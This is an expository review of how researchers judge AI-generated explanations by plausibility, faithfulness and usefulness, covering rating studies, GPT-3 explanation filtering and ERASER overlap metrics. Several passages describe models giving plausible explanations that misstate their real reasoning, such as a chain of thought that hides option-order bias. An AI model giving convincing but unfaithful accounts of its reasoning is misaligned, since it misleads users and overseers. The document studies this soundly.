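# Judging AI-generated explanations: how plausible they seem and how much they help

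## What plausibility means and what else an explanation is judged by

Many AI systems give an explanation along with an answer, either as a few sentences of reasons or as a set of marked words or image regions. Researchers in explainable AI, who study these explanations, have often judged them by whether people find them convincing. They can also ask whether an explanation accurately describes how the system reached its answer, or whether it helps people do better work. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, as an invented medical case shows.

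A patient arrives at a hospital with a fever, a cough and pain on breathing, and a nurse notes a swollen calf. An AI system reads the notes and the chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia, citing the fever, the cough and a shadow in the lower right lung. The doctor finds this explanation reasonable and prescribes antibiotics. But the patient has a blood clot in the lung, which can cause all of these signs. The system also hardly used the signs it cited. It relied mostly on the X-ray having come from the hospital's portable machine, which staff wheel to the beds of the sickest patients, because it had learned in training that X-rays from that machine mostly belong to people with pneumonia.

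The explanation is plausible but neither faithful nor useful. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true of the model (the trained program that turns the input into an output). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Usefulness is the measured effect of an explanation on a task someone performs with it. If the doctor would have ordered another scan after seeing only the word "pneumonia", the explanation did harm.

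Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness because many papers on explanation methods did not make clear which they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because legal consequences depend on it.

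Each of the three qualities can occur without the other two. The pneumonia explanation is plausible but neither faithful nor useful. A printout of every number and multiplication inside the model would be faithful, but it would not persuade the doctor or help a patient. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are only useful. It highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights never reflect how the model decided, and highlighted punctuation convinces no one. Users still do better with the highlights, because they trust the answers with the nicer-looking ones and are warned off the wrong answers.

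That example counts against the view in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), which treats usefulness as the ultimate goal, intelligibility as a precondition of usefulness, and plausibility as a precondition of intelligibility. On that view, an implausible explanation could never be useful. A defender might reply that the user is treating the commas as a warning, not as an explanation. The reply has some merit, but the user's accuracy still goes up, and a test of usefulness measures accuracy.

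*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives a less artificial example, taken from earlier work. An image classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a highlight explanation marks the snow. Snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf, but the explanation is faithful, and a developer would be very glad to have it. The usefulness of an explanation therefore always depends on who is using it and for what task.

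When an explanation looks odd, the reader also can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Had the system's explanation pointed to the portable machine, the doctor could not have known whether the model was relying on a bad shortcut or the explanation method had malfunctioned. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) lay out the combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation method. They find only one in which a person judging by how the explanation looks reaches the right conclusion.

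Whether an explanation is true about the patient is separate from whether it is plausible or describes the model accurately. The shadow on the lung, for example, was really there, even though the model made little use of it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that a user may find an explanation meaningful even when it misdescribes the model, gets the facts wrong or would not hold up among specialists in the field.

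### Forms of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered for the output, such as a coloured patch over the lower right lung or an underlined "fever" in the notes. When each word or pixel gets a score instead of a mark, researchers call the result a heat map.

A free-text explanation justifies an answer in ordinary sentences. In some systems, a separate component trained on explanations that people wrote produces it, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nothing in this arrangement guarantees faithfulness. A large language model can supply both the answer and the reasons, and its free-text explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) also use the term for highlights that the model produces itself and for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input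 that would have changed the answer.

Explanations also include chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer (such as "John has five apples and gives away two, so he has three left"). Because the steps come first, they may well shape the answer, and readers easily take them for a record of how the model reached it, but they aren't necessarily one. Agarwal and colleagues describe a language model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

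Agarwal and colleagues attribute this fluency to training, first on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback. Both teach a model to produce the kinds of reasons people give.

### Four definitions of plausibility

Researchers agree fairly well on what faithfulness means, but less on what plausibility means. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people. The pneumonia explanation convinced the doctor, so it was plausible to that doctor, but it might not be to a colleague who had noticed the swollen calf. Their 2020 wording doesn't specify what a person has to be convinced of. A later paper of theirs, quoted in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), describes plausibility as being convincing "towards the model prediction", whether or not the prediction is correct. By the later wording, the true explanation is implausible, because a doctor might readily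 believe that the system had relied on the portable machine but would be no more inclined to diagnose pneumonia for knowing it.

Agarwal and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Under this definition, an assessor can judge the argument without considering its effect on any particular reader. The pneumonia explanation is plausible in this sense because fever, cough and a shadow on the lung are sound medical grounds for suspecting the disease. The sceptical colleague could agree that they are and still disagree with the diagnosis.

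Under a third definition, an explanation is plausible if it matches what a human would cite. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes plausibility as conformity with human perception, and notes that metrics of this kind compare an explanation with prior knowledge unrelated to the model. The comparison needs a reference answer, and when the system's diagnosis is wrong, the result depends on which diagnosis physicians use to mark the evidence. The system's explanation matches poorly if they mark the evidence for the true diagnosis, which includes the swollen calf, and almost perfectly if they mark the evidence for pneumonia.

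*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) defines plausibility as the fit between an explanation and the user's understanding of how the model works, although its abstract also uses the "convincing" wording. A doctor who pictures the system inspecting lungs will find the shadow plausible. An engineer who has seen other systems rely on irrelevant equipment may find the portable machine more plausible, and would be right. Of the four definitions, this is the only one under which knowing more about AI, rather than medicine, changes how plausible an explanation is.

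*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against using plausibility as a criterion at all. It separates a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. In the broad sense, people directly judge how reasonable an explanation is. In the narrow sense, a program computes how far the explanation overlaps with features that people have marked. The narrow version is cheaper and more common, but a study that uses it can't directly show whether the explanation convinces the people it is meant for.

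### Ways of testing an explanation

Researchers can assess plausibility in the broad sense by asking people, but they can't assess faithfulness that way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input or the explanation and checking the output. They delete the highlighted words to see whether the answer changes, or cut a chain of thought off halfway to see whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the remaining steps probably played little part. Jacovi and Goldberg add that success on a task isn't evidence of faithfulness either, which their punctuation example illustrates.

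Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a classification of evaluations in 2017 that much of the field has adopted. Nauta and colleagues summarise its three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What it might look like in the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts in a real application | Hospital doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Volunteers use explanations to guess what the system will output for short case descriptions |
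| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; a computed measure stands in for people | A program measures the overlap between the system's highlights and a radiologist's marks |

The third level saves time and money, and it suits methods that aren't ready to be tested on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such measures were best for kinds of model that user studies had already shown to be interpretable. A model judge is a language model that rates explanations or performs the test task in place of a person. It also belongs at this level, even if its ratings look like a person's.

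The levels sort evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is, not by the quality being tested. A human-grounded study can ask volunteers how good an explanation seems or measure how well they perform with it, and Nauta and colleagues note that both fall under the same heading. An evaluation with users can therefore be a test of plausibility or of usefulness.

One way to test an explanation's usefulness is to measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Suppose the same patient had been X-rayed on the fixed machine instead. Someone who had read the explanation about the shadow on the lung would expect the model to output "pneumonia" again, and might well be wrong.

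Other tests assess the decisions that a person and an AI make together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) defines complementary performance as a team doing better than either the person or the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an AI in 85, their joint score must be above 85 to be complementary. A joint score of 83 would improve on the doctor's, but the hospital would do better by following the AI every time. This standard matters because when the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person can beat their own unaided score simply by deferring to it.

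To meet that standard, the doctor needs something close to appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, which was the doctor's mistake in the pneumonia case. Even after rejecting wrong advice, the doctor still has to find the clot.

Comparing people with and without explanations doesn't show whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or just its presence. Dembinsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining it closely. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information about the case, such as "the system compared this patient's data with its medical knowledge". Some researchers want more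 than a measured effect and ask whether explanations lead to action outside the laboratory. According to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues in *Position*, explanations rarely do.

### How common plausibility is as a criterion

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and kept 312 that introduced a new explanation method. A third of these gave only anecdotal evidence, typically a few sample explanations that looked right to the method's inventors, which is itself a judgment of plausibility. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation. 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers.

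The review calls plausibility "Coherence" and defines it as agreement with background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus. It is one of the review's twelve properties and is separate from "Correctness", the review's term for faithfulness. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that the review counted 68 papers using plausibility among the 181 with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) and ranked it first of the twelve.

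The review's text supports most of this. Its 58% of 312 papers comes to 181. It names Coherence and Output-completeness (whether an explanation covers enough to account for the model's output) as the two properties that papers evaluated most often, and it reports that 73 papers measured a single property, often Coherence. It does not give 68 as a count of such papers, so that figure is best treated as second-hand. Plausibility was clearly the most often evaluated property or close to it.

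The count also mostly reflects an earlier kind of explanation. The most common type in the 312 papers was scores for the importance of input features, and the search ended before self-explanations from large language models came into wide use. Plausibility was still one of the seven criteria used by Dembinsky and colleagues in 2025, when they sorted the automatic metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

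## Studies in which people rate or compare generated explanations

Some researchers measure plausibility by asking people to score each explanation on a scale or pick the better of two. The raters only read the explanations and don't use them for a task.

### Explaining moves in a video game

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) wanted a program to explain moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river. They called the explanations rationales, meaning justifications based on how a human would think about the move. A rationale did not have to reveal how the agent (the program playing the game) had decided. They accepted this because they wanted explanations that non-experts could follow and that the system could produce in real time.

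Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move while the player said aloud why they had made it. The researchers used the resulting data, more than 2,000 moves with reasons attached, to train a neural network to turn a description of the board and the latest move into a sentence like one a player might have said. One version of the network, the focused view, received only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog and tended to write short reasons about the next step. The other, the complete view, received the whole board and wrote longer reasons that looked ahead. For example, it explained one move to the right as a way to get nearer the centre and have more time to react to cars from either side.

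In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five videos, each showing one move with three rationales. The network had written one of them. Another was a random pick from the players' recorded reasons, and the third was the recorded reason that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Participants marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each rationale

- made them confident in the character's ability,
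- looked as if a human had made it,
- adequately justified the move, and
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the network scored significantly higher than the random reasons on all four statements, and lower than the hand-picked ones. Ehsan and colleagues concluded from this that the rationales were plausible. However, a random reason may mention cars that aren't on the screen, and they acknowledged that the baseline was low and that beating it shows only that the rationales are not nonsense.

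In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions side by side. The complete view made 48 of them more confident in the agent, against 15 for the focused view. Similar majorities preferred the complete view for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or had done something unexpected (45 to 18). One participant said that knowing the agent's plans would make it possible to catch mistakes before they happened. Another expected to find the faulty step in the robot's reasoning and fix it.

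Neither hope had much basis, because the two versions accompanied the same moves and the agent was no more far-sighted in one case than in the other. Human players, not an AI, had chosen the moves in the videos. Participants thought they saw better planning, but the difference came from how much of the board the sentence-writing network received as input. The study is good evidence about which style of explanation people like, but their extra confidence in the agent was unfounded.

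The fourth statement, about understanding, has a related weakness. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that the Frogger measures mainly concern perceived understanding. A participant can sincerely say that a rationale helped them understand the agent and still be wrong about what it will do next.

### GPT-3 against human writers

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to write explanations instead of training a network to do so. They used a version available in the summer of 2021. The prompt contained between 8 and 24 worked examples, each with a question, the correct answer and an explanation written by a person. It ended with a new question and its correct answer, and GPT-3 then wrote the explanation.

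They tried this on two tasks. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, had already written explanations for both tasks, collected in CoS-E and ECQA for CommonsenseQA and in e-SNLI for SNLI. The explanations varied greatly in quality. For a question about what applying for a job results in, the correct answer is "being employed", and the full CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". ECQA's writers were told to explain the correct answer and also why the other options were wrong.

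Three crowdworkers judged each of 250 questions per task. Each saw the question, the correct answer, a human explanation and one from GPT-3, and chose the better explanation. In the first round, the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt came from crowdsourced collections of explanations. For the second, the researchers carefully wrote 115 explanations and used those instead.

| Human explanations from | Crowdworkers' examples in the prompt: human / tie / GPT-3 preferred | Researchers' examples in the prompt: human / tie / GPT-3 preferred |
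|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 20.3% / 34.9% / 44.8% | 7.2% / 13.9% / 78.9% |
| ECQA | 52.7% / 12.9% / 34.4% | 44.5% / 9.7% / 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 63.6% / 11.6% / 24.8% | 49.6% / 9.7% / 40.7% |

When GPT-3 was prompted with good examples, crowdworkers preferred its explanations to the human-written ones in CoS-E by a wide margin, liked them about as much as those in ECQA, and preferred those in e-SNLI to GPT-3's. The paper's abstract says that crowdworkers "often prefer" GPT-3's explanations to existing human ones. That is accurate, but how often depends heavily on which dataset the human explanations come from.

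A head-to-head comparison also can't show whether the preferred explanation is good. For the job question, GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". This adds almost nothing to the question and answer, but all three raters preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, and two of the three preferred it to ECQA's.

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore ran a further study in which raters judged separate qualities. Raters first saw only the explanation and judged whether it was true and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added new information, whether that information supported the answer, whether there was enough of it, and whether the explanation was acceptable overall. The table gives average scores for four of these qualities, on a scale from −1 (every rater said no) to 1 (every rater said yes).

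| Quality | GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3 on SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's explanations had nearly perfect grammar but contained little information. ECQA's were more informative and supported the answer better, yet raters found them less acceptable. This may be partly because raters saw only the correct option, so ECQA's remarks about the other options could easily have seemed unnecessary. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the ratings slightly against ECQA.

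They also correlated each quality with overall acceptability. The correlation was 0.31 for grammar, 0.22 for supporting the answer, 0.17 for being factual and 0.05 for adding new information. None of these is strong, and the last is close to zero. Raters were about as willing to accept an explanation that added nothing new as one that did, although an explanation that only restates the answer doesn't help a reader check it.

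### Generating many explanations and filtering them

All three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the SNLI examples. To improve on this, Wiegreffe and colleagues had the model write explanations and crowdworkers judge them, instead of the usual approach of training a model to imitate explanations that crowdworkers write. Judging is quicker and cheaper than writing, and the crowdworkers needed less than 40 seconds to judge a set of five explanations.

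1. GPT-3 writes five explanations for each question. For the first it always picks the most probable next word. For the other four it picks words partly at random, so that the explanations differ.
2. Three crowdworkers mark each explanation as acceptable or not. The researchers collected these judgments for about 1,000 questions per task, or roughly 5,000 explanations.
3. The researchers train a second, much smaller language model on the judgments. This is the filter. It receives a question, the correct answer and an explanation, and outputs the probability that people would find the explanation acceptable.
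4. For a new question, GPT-3 again writes five explanations, and the system returns the one to which the filter gives the highest probability.

The four extra explanations were worse on average than the first. All three raters accepted only 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI. But when all five explanations were counted, the share of questions with at least one that all three raters accepted rose sharply, to 79.5% for CommonsenseQA and 51.2% for SNLI.

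Finding the good explanation among the candidates is difficult. Raters unanimously accepted the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability for 52.0% of the CommonsenseQA test questions, and the one the filter chose for 59.9%. On SNLI, the filter raised the rate from 32.0% to 38.7%. It still missed many of the good explanations available. The filter did nearly as well on SNLI when new crowdworkers supplied the test judgments (35.0%), so it had learned more than the preferences of particular raters.

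Part of what it had learned was superficial. The researchers trained another version that saw only the explanation, without the question or the answer. On CommonsenseQA, this version picked a unanimously accepted explanation 47.3% of the time, compared with 30.6% for random selection. Much of what makes people accept an explanation is apparently visible in its wording alone.

The full filter selected for more than good wording. In the CommonsenseQA cases where it replaced GPT-3's first explanation, the average score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and the score for supporting the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The gain in new information is surprising because the correlation between new information and acceptability was only 0.05. That correlation pooled GPT-3's explanations with the human ones, including ECQA's informative but unpopular ones, which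 may explain the difference. In new head-to-head comparisons, raters preferred the filtered explanations to CoS-E's 93.5% of the time and to ECQA's 70.1% of the time. Against e-SNLI's, the rate rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 43.2%.

The filter in effect predicts plausibility, because it was trained to choose explanations that people approve of. Nothing in its training depended on how GPT-3 arrives at answers.

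### Whose answer GPT-3 was explaining

In all these comparisons, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer along with the question, because in pilot studies they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. For the same reason, they told raters to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. This is a sensible way to compare pieces of writing, but it means that GPT-3 was justifying the dataset's answer, so its explanations were not self-explanations.

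Wiegreffe and colleagues also checked what GPT-3 would have answered on its own. It got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI questions right. Random guessing would get 20% and 33%. So for about half of the questions, GPT-3 had written an explanation for an answer it would not have chosen.

Raters' overall acceptability scores were no higher for questions that GPT-3 would have got right than for those it would have got wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the average was 0.5 for both groups. On SNLI, it was slightly higher for the questions GPT-3 would have got wrong (0.1 against −0.1). Scores for some individual qualities did differ. On CommonsenseQA, the score for supporting the answer was 0.7 when GPT-3 would have been right and 0.3 when it would have been wrong.

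If a model didn't reach an answer, an explanation for that answer can't faithfully describe how the model reached it. Raters found such explanations as acceptable as the others, so their approval was no evidence of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and advised against using GPT-3's explanations in real applications until researchers understand why it can generate explanations for answers it wouldn't give.

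GPT-3 is several generations old. A current model would get far more of these questions right, so it would less often defend an answer it would have rejected, but people's approval of an explanation would still not show whether the explanation is faithful.

### Experts and lay raters

Almost anyone can judge an explanation of what job applications lead to, but explanations of medical or financial predictions are harder, and the choice of raters matters more. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of nine AI experts with those of eleven lay people.

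Feustel and colleagues started from recorded conversations in which users had asked a system about its predictions of loan approval or diabetes risk. The system had answered by filling in fixed templates with the output of standard explanation methods. The researchers put the same information in a prompt for one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and had it write alternative replies, so the language model was explaining another model's predictions. Raters scored both replies in 20 dialogues from 1 to 5. They also saw the data from the prompt, with instructions to count anything that went beyond it as incorrect.

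| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay raters: template | Lay raters: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Perceived usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the language model's replies more coherent, more plausible and apparently more useful than the templates, but the experts rated them clearly lower on factual correctness. According to the paper's abstract, lay raters judged them more accurate than the templates, but that difference is small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so it is safer to say that lay raters did not notice the loss of accuracy that the experts saw.

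The loss was greatest for explanations based on SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature of the input pushed the prediction up or down. To help lay users, the original system had flipped the axis of its SHAP bar charts so that, for instance, positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes used the usual reading and got the direction of an effect wrong. A loan applicant might read that their savings had counted against them when they had helped. For factual correctness on these explanations, the experts gave the templates an average of 4.55 and the language model 2.35. Lay raters gave them 3.91 and 3.29, which was not a statistically significant difference, and still preferred the language model's versions overall.

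So ratings can expose errors if the raters can notice them and the questionnaire asks about them separately. If Feustel and colleagues had asked only about plausibility, the experts' answers would have favoured the less accurate replies.

The study is small, with five dialogues for each type of explanation. The lay raters came from the researchers' personal networks, and only seven of the 20 participants gave complete ratings for every dialogue. The significance tests treat each rating as independent, although a few people each gave many ratings. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, which probably helped the language model's ratings on everything except accuracy.

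Working with explanations can also lower experts' opinion of explanations in general. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would consider a system that explained its classifications in words, compared with one that gave only the classification. The researchers then had an hour to work through as many as they could of 70 social media texts, many of them abusive. Each text came with a reference explanation and, if they judged that one correct, three explanations by language models. When they answered the same questions again at the end, usefulness ratings had fallen by 47.78% and trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. More than half had given the top mark for usefulness before the exercise, but the most common mark afterwards was the second lowest.

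These participants lowered their opinion of usefulness, but nobody measured whether they classified abusive texts any better or worse with the explanations. The study as described also had no control group, so some of the fall may have come from spending an hour reading abuse or from very high initial expectations. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because a percentage fall on a five-point scale depends on whether the points are numbered from 0 or 1.

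Di Bonaventura and colleagues used FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5, mT0 and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These are all small open models that were modest even in 2024, so the result can't be carried over to current systems. The models' weaknesses may not explain all the rejections, since participants also rejected 38.55% of the reference explanations.

Participants most often named errors of logic as the main problem with the explanations, followed by vagueness. They mentioned cultural bias, invented content and irrelevant information less often. 73% said a good explanation should be coherent with human reasoning, while only 20% said it should be coherent with the model's reasoning, although the participants were AI researchers, who might have been expected to care about faithfulness. One wanted explanations to be useful, saying they should help "guide my own reasoning".

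### Disagreement among raters

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons before filtering, alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report 0.38. For factual correctness, Feustel and colleagues found almost no agreement among experts (0.02) or lay people (0.04), even though they calculated these figures from the three raters in each group who agreed best. The experts agreed most about the factual correctness of the SHAP explanations (0.30), so that result has somewhat more support than the rest.

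With agreement this low, the share of explanations counted as acceptable depends on how researchers combine the ratings. All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, while at least two of the three accepted 77.9%. For SNLI, the figures are 31.5% and 51.0%. Neither threshold is wrong, but the two give very different impressions of how good the explanations were.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear questions, and better instructions can reduce it. The rest reflects real differences between people. In the Frogger study, one participant thought that spelling mistakes made a rationale look more human. Another associated error-free rationales with humans, reasoning that a computer wouldn't understand what was going on. Both answers are sensible, and averaging the two participants' ratings would not represent either one's view.

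Beliefs about who produced an explanation also affect how people rate it. In *The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024), 20 participants judged spoken and written explanations of whether something was subtly sexist. Tone, grammar and the sophistication of the argument affected how they perceived an explanation, but the effect depended on whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

### When nearly every explanation gets full marks

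When raters approve of almost every explanation, they disagree less, but their ratings no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. This is a ceiling effect. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, though its main subject is something else.

Researchers studied self-consistency in two small Llama models from Meta that were explaining their own answers. An explanation is self-consistent if the words in the question that most influenced the model's answer also most influenced its explanation. The researchers estimated each word's influence on the answer and on the explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They had each model write five explanations per question. For the larger model on one set of common-sense questions, using one method of estimating influence, the correlation averaged 0.32 for the best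 of the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst. They then trained the models to prefer the more self-consistent explanations, which raised the average for that model from 0.18 to 0.21.

Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale to check that this training hadn't made the writing worse. The average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. Admoni and colleagues describe this as a sanity check, and it works as one because it shows that the explanations still read well. They state that annotators can't assess self-consistency, because it depends on signals inside the model.

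The scores were also close to the top of the scale. An average of 2.92 means that at most 8% of the marks were below the maximum. Yet the untrained models got between 13% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. If the 80 explanations were even roughly typical, some of those with full marks supported wrong answers.

A finer scale or a direct comparison would spread the scores out and help show which of two fluent explanations people like better.

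All the models in these studies predate 2026, and some of their visible faults, such as GPT-3's empty restatements or the misread bar charts, may be rarer in newer systems. If so, ceiling effects will become more common, as will explanations with errors that only a specialist can spot. Collecting ratings from more people won't solve either problem. To find out whether highly rated explanations also help people, researchers have to measure performance alongside the ratings, as Kunz and colleagues did in 2022.

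## Scoring plausibility by overlap with human explanations and by model judges

Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, so researchers often score explanations automatically. They can measure how closely an explanation matches one a person gave, or use a model judge to rate it.

### Comparing highlights with a person's marks

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support an answer. The texts include film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to check against sources. The benchmark has three scores, which researchers still use, for how closely a model's highlights match the human marks.

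Suppose a program classifies a film review as negative, and the review contains the sentence "This sequel is painfully slow and dull from start to finish." A person marks four words as evidence, "painfully slow and dull". The program gives five words as its explanation, "slow and dull from start", three of which the person also marked.

Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words that both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Here that is 3/6, or 0.5.

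Token F1 combines precision and recall, counted over tokens, which are words or parts of words. Precision is the share of the program's marked words that the person also marked, 3/5. Recall is the share of the person's marked words that the program also marked, 3/4. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the overlap divided by the total number of marks, 6/9 or about 0.67.

For a single pair of highlights, IOU and F1 contain the same information, since F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU). DeYoung and colleagues, however, count a highlighted passage as a match only if its IOU with a human-marked passage is above 0.5, and then calculate an F1 score from the number of matches. The passage in the example has an IOU of exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a match.

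The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is used for heat maps, which score every word. The researcher treats only the top-scoring word as highlighted, then the top two, and so on, and calculates precision and recall each time. The area under the curve is 1 if all the words the person marked score higher than all the others. Suppose the person marked "painfully slow and dull", and the program ranks "slow" highest, followed by "dull", "start", "and", "from" and "painfully". Precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6 as each of the person's four words is added. The average, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.85.

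None of the three scores depends on how the program reached its answer. Suppose it had learned in training that reviews containing the word "sequel" are nearly always negative, and had relied on that word alone. These are the scores for four possible explanations:

| Highlighted words | IOU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "slow and dull from start" | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| The same five words and "sequel" | 3/7 = 0.43 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
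| The whole sentence | 4/11 = 0.36 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| "sequel" | 0 | 0 |

The only faithful explanation scores zero, lower than one that highlights the whole sentence. A developer who chose an explanation method by these scores would reject the one that revealed the fault.

DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and score faithfulness separately. They measure how far the model's confidence falls when they delete the highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or keep only those words (sufficiency). In the example, deleting "sequel" would sharply lower the program's confidence, while deleting "slow and dull from start" would hardly affect it.

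### When people mark different words

Even if the program relied on sensible evidence, its score depends on who marked the text and what instructions they followed. Annotators often mark enough words to justify an answer and then stop, so a program that highlights other good evidence loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more complete marks for some of the test texts. They also measured how well people agreed with each other, usually by comparing one person's marks with the majority's. The average F1 ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking, so a program that scores 0.65 may do about as well as a person on the yes/no questions but much worse than a person on fact-checking.

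People disagree more on subjective tasks. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two datasets of hateful or offensive posts, one in English with three annotators per post and one in Portuguese with two. Agreement on which words to mark (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for English and 0.62 for Portuguese.

One English post insults people who support immigration. Annotator A marked "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists". Annotator C marked the same words except "liberal". Annotator B marked all of A's words except "illegal" and added "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A and C called the post hate speech, while B called it merely offensive, which may explain part of the difference. The IOU is 5/6 between A and C, 5/9 between A and B, and 4/9 between B and C. One of the models highlighted exactly A's six words, so its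 IOU would be 1 if scored against A alone and 5/9 against B alone.

The average IOU between annotators was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. The paper prints the same dataset name for both figures, but the 0.35 figure almost certainly belongs to the English posts, where annotators also agreed less by the other measure. That figure is well below the 0.5 that DeYoung and colleagues require for a match.

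Researchers usually deal with such differences by keeping only the words that most annotators marked. Muscato and colleagues object that this treats real differences of opinion as noise. They also tried keeping every word that any annotator marked, or weighting each word by how many annotators marked it.

The choice of plausibility measure can reverse a comparison between models. One type of model, trained on the words that a majority of annotators had marked, scored 0.14 on the F1 based on IOU and 0.75 on AUPRC. When it was trained on every word that any annotator had marked, it scored 0.50 and 0.24. Both measures are meant to measure plausibility, but across about ten versions of the models, the correlation between them was 0.01 on the English posts and 0.35 on the Portuguese ones.

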